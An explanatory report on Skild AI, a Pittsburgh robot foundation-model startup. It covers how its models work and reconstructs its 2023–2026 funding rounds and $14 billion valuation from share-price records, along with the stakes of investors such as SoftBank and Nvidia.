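# Skild AI's $14 billion valuation and the 2025–2026 funding boom for robot foundation models

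## What does Skild AI make, and what does a startup's valuation measure?

Skild AI is a robotics software company in Pittsburgh. Carnegie Mellon University professors Deepak Pathak and Abhinav Gupta founded it in May 2023, according to The Columbian. They set out to build one AI model, called the Skild Brain, that could control almost any robot for almost any job. In January 2026, investors put $1.4 billion into the company at a valuation of more than $14 billion, according to Skild AI's *Announcing Series C* (2026). Skild was then less than three years old and had first earned revenue in 2025.

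### The founders and their plan

Both founders, Pathak and Gupta, came to robotics from computer vision and deep learning. Pathak studied computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur, earned a doctorate at Berkeley and spent a year at Meta's AI research lab, according to Constellation Research's *Deepak Pathak*. Gupta graduated from the same institute and earned his doctorate at Maryland, according to the University of Maryland's *Softbank to invest $500 million in robotics startup Skild AI*. He became a tenured professor at Carnegie Mellon and was a founding member of the robotics group at Meta's lab, according to Sequoia's *Partnering with Skild* for the Meta role. Sequoia's account is favorable, and the firm had invested in Skild's first round.

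Much of their academic work dealt with how a robot can get enough experience to learn from. In 2016 Gupta and Lerrel Pinto published a system that learned to grasp objects from 50,000 tries and 700 hours of robot time. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues proposed rewarding a learning program for reaching situations it could not yet predict, so that it would explore without a person scoring every attempt. Later work trained walking robots in simulation before moving them onto real terrain. Skild AI's *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* (2025) lists these papers as precursors to the company's work. According to Sequoia, Pathak and Gupta had talked about starting a company for a decade before deciding in early 2023 that the techniques were ready.

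Some press accounts, including Oitzman's (2024) *Skild AI grabs $300M to build foundation model for robotics*, say that both founders left their professorships to start the company. This seems to be wrong, or no longer true, for at least Pathak. Lindahl (2026), writing for Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, describes Pathak as an associate professor who still leads a research group there.

Skild plans to sell software for robots that other companies make. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, describes the customers as robot manufacturers, who would build the software into their machines, and businesses that want automation without developing their own AI. Skild has announced partnerships with ABB Robotics and Universal Robots, two makers of industrial arms. The company told The Robot Report that it plans to serve businesses first and private homes later (*Skild AI raises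 $1.4B to build ‘omni-bodied’ robot brain*, 2026). The business is attractive because, as with other software, a model costs a lot to develop but little to copy. Skild also avoids the expense of a robot factory.

Skild has not kept strictly to this. In 2024 Oitzman reported that it was also developing a mobile robot for handling objects and a four-legged one for security and inspection. In April 2026 it bought Zebra Technologies' robotics automation business for cash and a stake in Skild. The purchase included a platform that coordinates warehouse robots with human workers, and Pathak told Bloomberg, in *Skild AI Acquires Zebra Technologies’ Robotics Automation Unit* (2026), that it would let Skild run an entire warehouse. That is a broader business than licensing a model, and probably a more labour-intensive one.

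### Programmed robots and trained robots

Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup from a kitchen counter into a dishwasher. Conventionally, an engineer bolts the arm in a known place, marks where the cup will stand, and programs the arm to go to that point, close the gripper to a set width, lift, turn, lower and open. This method works very well in a factory, where a fixture can hold every part in exactly the same spot and the arm can repeat the path for years. It works badly in a kitchen, because if the cup stands five centimetres to the left, the gripper closes on air unless the engineer has also added a camera and code to find the cup. The program can't handle a plate, and it won't run unchanged on an arm with different joints. Robotics and Automation News (2026) describes the same problem in warehouses, where a company that changes its robot largely has to start again. Factories also have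 to reprogram their robots when the product changes. Skild AI's *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics* gives the example of an assembly line for Nvidia computer systems, where every robot used to need reprogramming for each new product cycle.

A robot foundation model learns how to move through training instead of following a path written by a programmer. It is a large neural network, trained on varied robot, video and simulation data, that its developer means to reuse across many tasks and machines. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the movements it produces come close to those in successful examples or earn a high score in simulation. On the robot, the network uses the latest camera image and the positions of the joints to compute the next short stretch of movement. It repeats this, many times a second in some systems. If someone nudges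 the cup, the next image changes and so does the next movement, without a programmer having to plan for the nudge.

The machine a model controls is called its embodiment. A single arm on a counter is one embodiment, and a two-handed humanoid standing at the sink is another. The job with the cup is the same for both, but the motor commands have almost nothing in common because the machines differ in number of joints, limb length and camera placement. Skild's central claim is that one model can handle these differences, even on machines absent from its training data. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025), who work outside Skild, call the transfer of learned behaviour between embodiments a major challenge, even for models trained on data from many robots.

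Their review also strictly defines the most common design, the vision-language-action model, or VLA. A VLA must take in both camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the cup in the dishwasher", and it must itself generate the commands that move the robot. A language model that reads the instruction and then picks "grasp" from a menu of preprogrammed movements does not count. Developers usually start with a network already trained on pictures and text from the web, and then train it further on robot data. Not every robot foundation model is built this way, and Skild is scornful of developers who add a little robot data to a vision-and-language model. The company argues that such a model can identify a cup but has little information about how to handle one.

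Teleoperation is the most direct way to supply that information. A person uses a hand-held controller or a copy of the robot arm to guide the arm remotely as it picks up the cup and places it in the rack. A computer records the images, joint positions and commands. Repeating the task many times, with different cups in different places, produces a set of examples in the form the network needs.

Picking up a cup is harder for a robot than doing a backflip, though it looks less impressive. In a backflip, the robot mostly has to control its own body in free space, a physics problem that computers have handled for decades. To pick up a cup or climb stairs, it has to keep correcting its movement based on what it sees. Pathak and a Sequoia partner made this argument at a conference, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Robots are really advancing because they’re learning to think for themselves*. Roboticists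 call the pattern Moravec's paradox: many things that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa.

Oitzman describes two routes for a startup. On the "vertical" route, it picks one market problem, designs a machine for it and trains a model for that machine alone. This carries less risk and leaves the company in control of the whole product. Skild is on the "horizontal" route, with one model for any machine and any task. The possible market is far larger, but only if reusing the model costs little. In 2025 Skild wrote that it still trains the general model further, on targeted real-world data, to give customers a working product. If this takes little work, a sale is similar to a software licence. But if every customer needs months of it, Skild will look more like an engineering contractor, whose costs rise with its sales, and investors pay much less for contractors.

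### Why the data do not exist already

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and people had already written the text used to train them and put it online for other reasons. There is no comparable record of human movement. People put cups into dishwashers every day without recording the angle of each joint or the force of each finger.

*A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) estimates that Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of recordings from many robots, holds about 1/200,000 as many tokens (small units of data, such as word fragments) as the text collections used to train large language models. A year later, despite considerable money and effort, *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (2026) still put robot data several orders of magnitude behind web data. It gave this as one reason robot models have not yet improved with scale the way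 language models did.

Teleoperation cannot easily close such a gap, because each recording takes a person, a robot and real time. Skild's engineers say that a true robot foundation model needs trillions of examples, and that collecting 100 trillion would take years even if everyone on earth helped. Their arithmetic is right, since each of eight billion people would have to make 12,500 recordings, which would take more than three years at ten a day. But the engineers don't explain in their post how they arrived at the target, and a company that trains mainly on other sources has an interest in a target that teleoperation cannot meet.

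Those other sources, simulation and videos of people, are cheap but less faithful to what a robot experiences. A video of a hand closing on a cup doesn't show how hard the hand grips, and a human hand works differently from a robot's gripper. A simulator can produce practice runs around the clock, but it only approximates real physics. *Vision-Language-Action in Robotics* (2026), a survey of robot data sets, describes a persistent trade-off between the fidelity and cost of data, and finds that this trade-off limits large-scale collection.

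Scarcity also gives investors a reason to invest early. Pathak argues that the first company to deploy will win. Its robots will generate data that rivals can't download, and that data will improve its model and attract more customers. If he is right, investors who wait for proof will miss the winner. But this is a forecast, and Skild benefits when investors believe it, whether or not it is true.

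### How a funding round produces a valuation

A young company that needs a lot of money usually raises it by selling new shares to venture investors rather than borrowing. These investors are firms that buy stakes in private companies and hope to sell them years later for far more. Each sale of new shares is called a round. The early ones are seed rounds, and later ones are called Series A, Series B and so on. The company negotiates the share price with the investors, who are usually led by one of them.

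A hypothetical company has 9 million shares. Its founders and an investor agree on a pre-money valuation, the company's worth before the new investment, of $90 million, or $10 a share. The investor then pays $10 million for 1 million new shares. The company now has 10 million shares at $10 each, which gives it a post-money valuation of $100 million, and the investor owns 10% of the company. Skild's January round had roughly these proportions but was 140 times as large.

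In this example, the company has received only $10 million in cash. The other $90 million is inferred by applying the price of the newest shares to all the others, which nobody bought or sold that day. Strebulaev and Vasconcelos explain in *Why Private VC-Backed Cos. Need A New Valuation Method* that the post-money valuation is the share price in the latest round multiplied by the "fully diluted" number of shares, which includes shares the company has promised, for instance to employees with stock options.

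They object that the rule treats all shares alike. Venture investors normally buy preferred shares, which carry rights that the ordinary shares of founders and employees lack. The most common is the right to be repaid first. Suppose the investor in the example has this right and the company later sells for $40 million. A tenth of that would be $4 million, but the investor takes back the full $10 million, and the owners of the other 9 million shares divide $30 million, or $3.33 a share. The investor does as well by giving up the right and taking a tenth only if the company sells for $100 million or more. Each $10 therefore bought a share plus a kind of insurance. Multiplying $10 by all 10 million shares counts the insurance for every share, although only the investor's 1 million shares carry it.

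Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, measured how much share terms inflate reported valuations. They took the terms of 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, from legal filings and valued each class of share separately. The reported valuations were on average 48% higher than the values calculated this way, and 14 were more than double. In the working-paper version, 32% of the companies gave recent investors priority over all other investors, and 14% guaranteed them a return if the company went public. These companies raised their money before the present AI boom. A startup in high demand among investors can perhaps refuse such terms, which would bring its reported valuation closer to its actual value. Skild's January announcement names the investors and the valuation but gives no share terms.

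Correcting for share terms doesn't settle whether the investors were right to pay $10. On a stock exchange, people who think a company's price is too high can push it down by selling shares or betting against them. A venture round has no such mechanism. The company chooses whom to approach, and the doubters decline, so the price reflects only the views of the few who accept. It then stays fixed until the next round, perhaps for a year or more, whatever happens to the company. Investors from earlier rounds may also welcome a high price because it raises the value of their existing shares. However, a lead investor can often study accounts, contracts and unreleased products that outsiders don't see, and it invests its clients' money based on what it finds. A valuation is therefore decent evidence of what a few informed and optimistic investors believed at the time of the round.

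Investors often compare such prices using the revenue multiple, a company's valuation divided by its yearly revenue. If the invented company sells $5 million of software a year, its multiple at a $100 million valuation is 20. A growing company can make its multiple look lower by dividing by run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. For example, $1 million in December becomes a run-rate of $12 million, even if the company brought in only $5 million that year. Skild has published both kinds of figure. The Next Web's *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain* (2026) gives revenue of around $30 million for 2025 and a run-rate of $100 million in September 2026.

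## How did the valuation rise from the first round to more than $14 billion?

Skild has sold shares in four rounds. The price per share rose from $0.47 in the first round, in 2023, to $64.95 in the fourth, in January 2026, according to Forge's *Skild AI stock*. Forge, which runs a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates their valuations from certificates of incorporation, the legal documents that define an American company's classes of shares. Access IPOs' *Skild Stock*, which relies on the data company Caplight, lists the same share prices for the last three rounds.

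The table lists the four rounds, along with two sets of talks that the press reported before a deal was complete.

| Round | Date | Amount | Led by | Valuation | Price per share | What Skild had made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | May to August 2023 | $14.5 million | Lightspeed, Sequoia | About $58 million (Forge's estimate) | $0.47 | Nothing beyond the founders' academic work |
| Series A | July 2024 | $300 million | Lightspeed, Coatue, SoftBank, Jeff Bezos | $1.5 billion | $8.28 | Written claims about an early model |
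| Talks | Early 2025 | $500 million | SoftBank | $4 billion | – | The same |
| Series B | April to June 2025 | About $500 million | SoftBank | $4.5 or $4.7 billion | $23.45 and $25.02 | The same |
| Talks | December 2025 | More than $1 billion | SoftBank, Nvidia | About $14 billion | – | Videos of the Skild Brain, from July |
| Series C | January 2026 | $1.4 billion | SoftBank | More than $14 billion | $64.95 for most shares | Results on adapting to damaged or unfamiliar robots |

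### From the seed round to $1.5 billion

Two venture capital firms, Lightspeed and Sequoia, led the seed round. Lightspeed's *Skild is bringing Generative AI to the real world* (2024) gives its size as $14.5 million. Forge lists $13.1 million on 12 May 2023, the month Pathak and Gupta founded the company, while Nasdaq Private Market's *Skild AI Stock* lists $14 million on 10 August. The August date fits better with Lightspeed's statement in July 2024 that the round was less than a year old. Skild may have created the shares in May and kept selling them over the summer.

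Forge's estimate of $58.4 million for the whole company implies that the seed investors received more than a fifth of it. They were backing two professors with a strong research record and a company that had barely started work. At the January 2026 price, the 27.9 million seed shares in Forge's record would be worth about $1.8 billion on paper.

On 9 July 2024 Skild came out of "stealth", a startup's period of working without publicity, and announced its Series A. Skild AI's *Announcing our $300M Series A Funding* (2024) gives the valuation as $1.5 billion and lists Lightspeed, Coatue, SoftBank and Jeff Bezos's investment firm as joint leaders of the round. Latham & Watkins (2024), the law firm that advised Skild on the deal, reports the same terms.

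The share price had risen almost 18-fold in about a year, by far the largest step in Skild's history. Little public evidence supported the rise. Skild wrote that its model had shown "emergent capabilities", or skills nobody had specifically trained, in handling objects, walking and navigation. Lightspeed's examples were robots avoiding obstacles and manipulating objects even when their fingers slipped. Neither reported a measured result, and both had a financial stake in Skild. Lightspeed also wrote that Skild would start by building industrial robots, so there was apparently no product to judge yet.

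Some later reports get the dates wrong. Digital Watch's *Nvidia and Samsung invest in Skild AI, boosting robotics innovation* and Capacity's *Robotics revolution* (2025) place the Series A in 2023, but announcements by Skild and its lawyers confirm that it took place in July 2024. Arise TV's *Robotics Startup Skild AI Surges Past $14 Billion Valuation* dates the $4.5 billion valuation of 2025 to mid-2024, when Skild was valued at $1.5 billion. The valuation rose from $1.5 billion to $14 billion in 18 months, faster than the wrong dates suggest.

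### The Series B and its conflicting figures

Early in 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, was negotiating to invest $500 million in Skild at a valuation of $4 billion. McKay's *Skild AI Eyes Major Funding from SoftBank* relays that report, including the caveat that the talks might not lead to a deal. They did lead to a round of about that size, the Series B, but Skild seems never to have announced it. The list of earlier releases beneath its Series C press release has nothing between the 2024 round and a demonstration video. The public figures for the Series B therefore come from unnamed insiders and commercial databases, and they differ on the valuation, date and amount.

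In June 2025, Bloomberg's *Nvidia, Samsung Plan Investments in Robotics Startup Skild AI* reported that the deal would value Skild at around $4.5 billion, citing people with knowledge of it. Six months later, Reuters' *SoftBank, Nvidia looking to invest in Skild AI at $14 billion valuation* put the valuation at $4.7 billion, citing the data firm PitchBook.

Forge's record offers a way to reconcile the two. It divides the Series B into $218 million of shares at $23.45 and $282 million at $25.02, which add up to $500 million. The Series A valuation of $1.5 billion, divided by its share price of $8.28, implies that Skild had about 181 million shares in mid-2024. If Skild created no others before the Series B, the first group of buyers would have brought the total to about 190 million shares, worth $4.5 billion at $23.45 each. The second group would have added 11 million, raising the total value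 to $4.7 billion at the same price.

So both figures could be right, one from before the last of the money arrived and the other from after. Caplight's record fits this reading, since it shows a smaller round of $230 million at $4.5 billion. The match isn't proof, because the calculation starts from a rounded figure of $1.5 billion. A simpler calculation also gives $4.5 billion, by adding the $500 million investment to the $4 billion that the *Financial Times* reported. If the higher price of $25.02 applies to every share, as is usual in valuations, Skild was already worth about $5 billion.

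Sources date the round differently, probably because investors joined in stages. Caplight dates it to 29 April 2025 and Forge to 15 May. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia and SoftBank to invest $1B in robotic brains startup Skild AI* (2025) also gives May. On 12 June, Bloomberg still described Nvidia's and Samsung's investments as plans.

Digital Watch, citing Bloomberg, puts SoftBank's commitment at $100 million, a fifth of the $500 million round it led. Nvidia planned to add $25 million and Samsung $10 million, which leaves about $365 million from investors whose individual amounts are not public. These included LG's venture arm, according to Reuters, and the ARK Venture Fund, which is open to ordinary savers, according to Access IPOs. Nasdaq Private Market records the entire Series B as $100 million on 12 June. That matches SoftBank's contribution and the date of Bloomberg's article, so the database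 has probably mistaken one investor's part for the whole.

Skild unveiled its first general-purpose model in July 2025, according to Reuters. By then its share price had nearly tripled from the Series A. Investors may well have watched private demonstrations, but outsiders could not check what they saw.

### The Series C

In December 2025 Reuters reported that SoftBank and Nvidia were discussing a funding round for Skild of more than $1 billion at a valuation of about $14 billion. Its reporters had seen a term sheet, a preliminary summary of the deal's main conditions, and a source expected the deal to close before Christmas. In July Skild had already posted videos of robots picking up dishes and climbing stairs, and it had announced partnerships with LG's computing subsidiary and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, SiliconANGLE noted.

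Skild announced the $1.4 billion round on 14 January 2026. It was about $400 million larger than the December reports had suggested, according to SiliconANGLE's *Robot software startup Skild AI raises $1.4B round backed by Nvidia* (2026). Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Skild AI Valued Above $14 Billion in New Round* (2026) described the valuation as more than triple that of seven months earlier, counting from Bloomberg's own report in June. The interval was eight months if counted from Forge's date for the Series B.

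Not everyone in the round paid the same price. Forge lists five classes of Series C shares, which again add up to the announced total:

- 19.9 million shares at $64.95, for $1,294 million
- 88,000 shares at $44.97, for $4 million
- 4.6 million shares at $22.48, for $102 million

(The first line combines three classes.) Almost a fifth of the new shares therefore sold for about a third of the $64.95 headline price, slightly less than Series B investors had paid per share the previous spring. At the headline price, those shares would have cost $296 million, so their buyers saved about $194 million.

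Discounts like this often arise when an investor gives a company money before the round in return for the right to convert it into shares later at a price agreed in advance. But this discount may have a different explanation. One of the three full-price classes contains 9,115,765 shares, which is within one share of twice the 4,557,882 in the class priced at $22.48. That is very unlikely to be chance. Perhaps one investor or group received the right to buy one discounted share for every two at full price. If so, it paid an average of $50.80 a share, which would value the company at about $11 billion. This remains a guess, because Forge doesn't identify the buyers of each class, and Nasdaq Private Market splits the $1.4 billion differently, into $1,090 million and $310 million. It is fairly clear, though, that the average price across the whole round was about $57, or 12% below the price behind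 the $14 billion valuation.

Forge also lists the rights attached to the shares, and these look mild. Investors in every round have the usual right to be repaid first, up to the price they paid, and no round ranks ahead of another. Some startups in Gornall and Strebulaev's study had promised to repay their newest investors before earlier ones, but Skild apparently has not. Investors have paid about $2.2 billion in total, so the Series C buyers would recover their money in any sale above roughly that amount, which is 84% below the January valuation. This assumes that Skild has no large debts and that no later investor obtains a higher rank. These rights also normally end when a company lists on a stock exchange.

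Based on share counts, the Series C buyers together own about 11% of Skild. This is slightly more than the 10% obtained by dividing $1.4 billion by $14 billion, because some of them paid less per share. Several, including SoftBank, Lightspeed and Sequoia, also hold shares from earlier rounds.

The four rounds total slightly more than $2.2 billion, and Forge lists $2.22 billion. Nearly two thirds of that came in January 2026. Arise TV gives the total loosely as "roughly $2 billion." Some other totals are about $1.7 billion because they leave out the Series B. The Robot Report, for instance, mentioned only the $300 million raised in 2024 as earlier funding, which adds up to $1.7 billion with the $1.4 billion from January 2026. The omission is understandable because Skild never publicized the Series B.

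### How much an existing share gained

Skild's valuation rose from $1.5 billion at the Series A to $14 billion at the Series C, a factor of 9.3. Existing shareholders gained proportionally less, because each new valuation includes the cash that new investors paid in.

The gain on existing shares excludes the new money raised in each round. If $14 billion is the post-money valuation, Skild was worth $12.6 billion before the $1.4 billion arrived, or 2.8 times its $4.5 billion Series B valuation. The headline figures give 3.1 times. Subtracting the $500 million raised in the Series B from $4.5 billion leaves $4 billion, or 2.7 times the Series A valuation. Multiplying the two increases gives a total gain of about 7.5 times. Using $4.7 billion for the Series B shifts some of the gain from the $1.4 billion round to the Series B, but the total stays at about 7.5 times.

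Following a single shareholder gives the same result. Someone with 1% of Skild after the Series A had a stake worth $15 million. The Series B investors took 11% of the company, which reduced that stake to 0.89%, worth $40 million. The Series C investors took another 10%, which left the shareholder with 0.8% of a $14 billion company. That stake was worth $112 million, 7.5 times its original value.

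Forge's share prices make it possible to check this estimate against what investors actually paid.

| Step | Headline valuations | Estimate after subtracting new money | Actual share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A to Series B | 3.0 times | 2.7 times | 2.8 times |
| Series B to Series C | 3.1 times | 2.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Series A to Series C | 9.3 times | 7.5 times | 7.8 times |

(The last column uses $23.45 for the Series B. Investors who paid $25.02 gained 2.6 times by January.)

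The estimate assumes that all the valuations are post-money, although Skild has not used that term. If $14 billion were the value before the investment, the value of existing shares would have risen by the full factor of 3.1 in the last step. The estimate also assumes that all the money went to the company for new shares, not to earlier shareholders selling theirs, and that every buyer in a round paid the same price, which Forge's list contradicts.

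Finally, it assumes that Skild created no new shares for employees between rounds. Any such shares would reduce the gain on each share, because the same $12.6 billion would be divided among more of them. This does happen in young companies, and it appears to have happened earlier at Skild. Forge's figures imply that the share count rose from about 124 million after the seed round to 144 million just before the Series A. The roughly 20 million new shares were presumably in large part for employees.

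The actual gain was higher than 7.5 times, even though employee shares would have lowered it, probably because "more than $14 billion" means noticeably more. The 181 million shares implied by the Series A, plus those that Forge lists for the Series B and C, make about 226 million, which are worth $14.7 billion at $64.95 each. On the same count, the company was worth about $13.1 billion before the Series C money. This matches the December talks, in which $1 billion of new money was to bring Skild to about $14 billion. Perhaps Skild and its investors fixed the share price in December and then let in another $400 million at that price. If so, the extra money raised the valuation without investors thinking any more highly of the company than they had a month before.

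Skild AI's share price rose almost equally in the Series B and the Series C, taking about ten months for the first increase and eight for the second.

### Since January 2026

As of mid-November 2026, Forge listed no Skild round after the Series C. *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (Tutova, 2026) still gave the company's valuation as $14 billion in August. In April, Skild paid partly in its own shares for Zebra's automation business, so it may now have more shares outstanding, but the acquisition did not set a new public price.

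In the meantime, two marketplaces publish estimates of what a share would fetch. Nasdaq Private Market put it at $69.39 on 1 October 2026, which is 7% above the January price. Forge's estimate on 14 November was $78.55, or 21% above, and it translates this into a valuation of $16.9 billion. The direction is plausible, given that Skild has since released a new model, S1, and reported much higher revenue, as The Next Web described in September. (Nasdaq Private Market also displays a "last trade" of $234 for Skild. Beside it stands a highest bid well above the lowest offer, which makes no sense in a working market, so these quotes are probably placeholders.)

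These estimates deserve much less weight than a funding round. Forge calculates its price from bids, trades and other public data, and warns that it may be based on very few of these. In November, bids for Skild on Forge's marketplace totaled only about $203,000, compared with a valuation of $16.9 billion. The estimate also showed no sign of the last jump in valuation. In November 2025 it was $24.63 a share, close to the Series B price, and within weeks SoftBank and Nvidia were negotiating at a valuation that implied about $65.

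## Who paid, and what do they gain besides shares?

SoftBank led the Series C. In its post about the round, Skild AI names 20 other investors but does not say how much any of them paid. Many already owned Skild shares or do business with the company, so they may have had reasons besides Skild's expected profits to accept a $14 billion valuation.

| Investor | Known earlier stake | Known business tie to Skild |
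|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Series A and B | Has agreed to buy ABB's robotics business, a Skild partner |
| Nvidia, through its venture arm NVentures | Series B | Supplies computing, develops software with Skild, uses its robots |
| Lightspeed, Sequoia | Seed and Series A | None |
| Coatue, Felicis | Series A | None |
| Bezos Expeditions | Series A | Two Amazon funds joined the Series A |
| LG | Series B | Partnership with LG's computing subsidiary |
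| Schneider Electric, CommonSpirit, Salesforce Ventures | None | Skild calls them strategic investors |
| Macquarie Capital, 1789 Capital | None | None |

(The Series A entries come from Skild's Series A announcement. The full list of Series B investors is not public, so some of the apparent newcomers may have bought shares then.)

A strategic investor is a company that invests partly to gain things such as supply, sales or access to technology. Skild calls LG, Schneider Electric, CommonSpirit and Salesforce Ventures strategic investors, but doesn't explain what each wants. CommonSpirit runs hospitals and looks most like a future customer. Schneider makes electrical and automation equipment, so it could be a customer or a sales partner.

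SiliconANGLE and Skild's press release also list Samsung Electronics as an investor, but Skild's post of the same day omits it. Skild doesn't seem to have explained the difference. Samsung had planned to put $10 million into the Series B, so it was probably already a shareholder and may have added a small amount. IQT, which invests on behalf of American intelligence agencies, appears in the post but not in the press release. Each of Skild's lists omits an investor that the other includes, so careless drafting is a likelier explanation than a withdrawal by Samsung.

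### SoftBank's plan for robots

SoftBank is building up businesses in AI chips, robots, data centres and energy. In August 2026 its finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said the group held more than 30 physical AI businesses, according to the transcript in AllMind's *Q1 2026 Softbank Corp Earnings Call*. "Physical AI" is an investors' label for AI that acts in the physical world, and Goto used it for robots, factory automation and self-driving vehicles. He added that few companies in the field make a profit and that "we don't really know who will be the winner". An investor with that many holdings can pay a high price for one without expecting it to succeed, as long as a few large gains would cover the losses on the rest.

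The biggest purchase in this plan is ABB's robotics business, one of the world's main makers of industrial robot arms. SoftBank agreed in October 2025 to buy it for $5.375 billion (SoftBank Group, *Acquisition of ABB Ltd’s Robotics Business*, 2025). The business has about 7,000 employees, and in 2024 it had revenue of $2.28 billion, down 7% from the year before, and an operating profit of $277 million. SoftBank wrote that technology from its existing robotics holdings, including Skild, would complement ABB's machines and expertise.

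Skild already has a partnership with ABB Robotics. If the purchase goes through, SoftBank will own a robot manufacturer and part of a company that supplies its software. If a Skild model then made ABB's arms easier to install, SoftBank could benefit from both ABB's sales and its Skild shares. Goto said part of SoftBank's job is getting portfolio companies to work together.

SoftBank made the two deals three months apart. It agreed to pay 2.4 times yearly revenue for ABB's robotics business, while Skild's valuation was more than 450 times its 2025 revenue of about $30 million. SoftBank was evidently paying for expected growth at Skild, since ABB's robotics business already has 76 times Skild's revenue.

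The ABB purchase is now in doubt. On 4 November 2026 SoftBank received notice that China's office for security reviews of foreign investment had prohibited the acquisition in China, according to EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank’s Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026). As of 7 November, the companies had not said how this affected the global deal. In August Goto still expected to complete the purchase by the end of the year. China is the world's largest market for industrial robots, so the business would be much less valuable to SoftBank without its Chinese part.

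SoftBank pays for its AI investments by selling older holdings and borrowing against those it keeps. It invested more than $40 billion from April to December 2025, including $22.5 billion in a follow-on investment in OpenAI completed in December, according to AlphaSense's *SoftBank Group Corp. Earnings*. In the same period it sold $21.3 billion of shares in T-Mobile, Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia. It raised another $15.9 billion by borrowing against holdings such as its shares in the chip designer Arm, and also issued bonds. For the ABB purchase, it has arranged loans of about $1.8 billion, a third of the price, according to *MoFo Advises SoftBank on US$1.8 Billion Equiv. Senior Term Loan Financing* (2026) by its law firm, Morrison Foerster.

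In August 2026 SoftBank also arranged to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI shares, so its ability to fund robot companies depends partly on OpenAI's value. SoftBank's policy is to keep its net debt below 25% of the value of its holdings, and in June the figure was only 13%. But the value of those holdings, net of debt, fell 19% between the end of June and the August call, from ¥72.3 trillion to roughly ¥58.3 trillion. If that decline continued, Skild's lead investor could be short of money at the next round for reasons unrelated to robotics.

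SoftBank may also want to sell some of its robotics holdings to the public. The Daily Upside's *SoftBank Maps Out $100 Billion Robotics Spinoff* relays a *Financial Times* report that SoftBank founder Masayoshi Son plans to combine existing holdings into a company called Roze AI and list it. It is unclear whether Skild would be included, but a high price for Skild would help the sale either way, because investors often value a company by the prices of similar ones.

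### How a new price raises the value of old shares

SoftBank had bought Skild shares in the Series A and Series B, and the higher price in the Series C raised the value of those shares on its books. SoftBank records most unlisted shares at fair value, an estimate of what a buyer would pay for them today (SoftBank Group, 2025). Private companies' shares rarely change hands, so a new funding round usually provides the best evidence for that estimate. When the round sets a higher price, existing investors can report a gain without selling.

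SoftBank's reported $100 million commitment to the Series B would have bought about 4.3 million shares at $23.45 each. At the main Series C price of $64.95, these were worth $277 million, a paper gain of $177 million in about eight months. SoftBank's share of the Series A is not public, but every $10 million invested in that round had become $78 million. With debt limited to 25% of the value of its holdings, the $177 million gain also lets SoftBank borrow about $44 million more.

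SoftBank does not appear to have published a gain on Skild, and even a large one would be hard to find in its results. Quartz (2026) reported that SoftBank's Vision Fund arm gained about $46 billion in the year to March 2026. OpenAI accounted for $42.1 billion of that, leaving about $4 billion for all the fund's other holdings. Bloomberg's *SoftBank Profit Jumps After Emboldened Son Bets More on OpenAI* (2026) described gains outside OpenAI as "lackluster" in the quarter of Skild's Series C. Goto mainly credited Intel and ByteDance for the following quarter's gains. SoftBank also groups some robot companies under a separate unit, Robo Holdings, so the Vision Fund's figures may not include Skild.

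SoftBank probably didn't overpay deliberately in January to make its earlier shares look better. Suppose Skild was worth half the Series C price and SoftBank invested $500 million. SoftBank would have wasted $250 million in cash, while the inflated price would have added about $138 million to the reported value of its Series B shares. Its Series A shares would add to that gain, but all of these gains would be on paper and would last only until someone set a lower price.

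An investor is more tempted to support a high price when it holds many cheap early shares and has little new money at stake. The shares from the seed round, which Lightspeed and Sequoia led, gained almost $1.2 billion on paper between the Series B and the Series C. Venture firms show such gains to their clients as evidence of their performance, often while asking them for money for the next fund. Lightspeed and Sequoia both bought again in the Series C, and even a small purchase would have supported the new price. But SoftBank led the round, so it probably had more influence on the price than they did.

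### Nvidia as investor, supplier and customer

Nvidia planned to invest $25 million in the Series B and joined the Series C, but has not disclosed how much it invested in the latter. It also supplies much of what Skild needs to build its models. According to Nvidia, Skild developed S1, its latest model, on Nvidia's computing systems and uses Nvidia's simulation software to train and test its robots. The two companies are also writing software that calculates how robots touch and grip solid objects, and Nvidia will make it available to all developers.

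Nvidia also uses Skild's robots. The two companies and Foxconn, a contract manufacturer, are deploying two-armed robots that assemble Nvidia's Blackwell computer systems. In one demonstration, a robot installed a metal bar that carries electric current and fastened 16 screws. Gupta told Crow (2026, *Skild AI plans 2027 rollout for S1 general-purpose robot brain*) that S1 reached 98.9% accuracy at Nvidia's Houston factory after three hours of data collection. An earlier Skild model needed three days of data to reach 95%.

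Some of the money that Skild raised will return to Nvidia:

1. Nvidia and the other investors pay Skild for new shares.
2. Skild spends part of the money on computing. It can buy Nvidia's chips or rent them from a cloud company.
3. If Skild buys chips, most of that spending reaches Nvidia. If it rents, the cloud company uses part of the rent to pay for chips, and the rest covers buildings, electricity, staff and its own profit.
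4. The computing helps Skild to improve its model. If this attracts customers, Skild can sell its next shares at a higher price, and Nvidia's stake gains value.

How much of the $1.4 billion round returns to Nvidia as sales depends on Skild's budget, which is not public. Skild plans to expand its simulations, video data, teleoperation and customer deployments. Simulation and model training require many chips, but teleoperation and deployments mostly require people and robots. If Skild spends a quarter of the round on computing and 40% of that reaches Nvidia, Nvidia gets $140 million. If Skild spends 60% and 70% of that reaches Nvidia, it gets about $590 million. These percentages are guesses, but if they are roughly right, between a tenth and two fifths of the round could return to Nvidia, probably over several years.

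This would not make the investment profitable by itself. Even on the higher guess, Nvidia gets back only 42 cents of each dollar it invests, and the cost of making the chips comes out of that. It gains more when Skild spends other investors' money on its chips. If Nvidia's name helped Skild attract those investors, a small stake may have helped bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in orders. But Skild would have needed chips anyway, and an extra $590 million over several years is little reason to overpay for a startup when Nvidia's yearly sales run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

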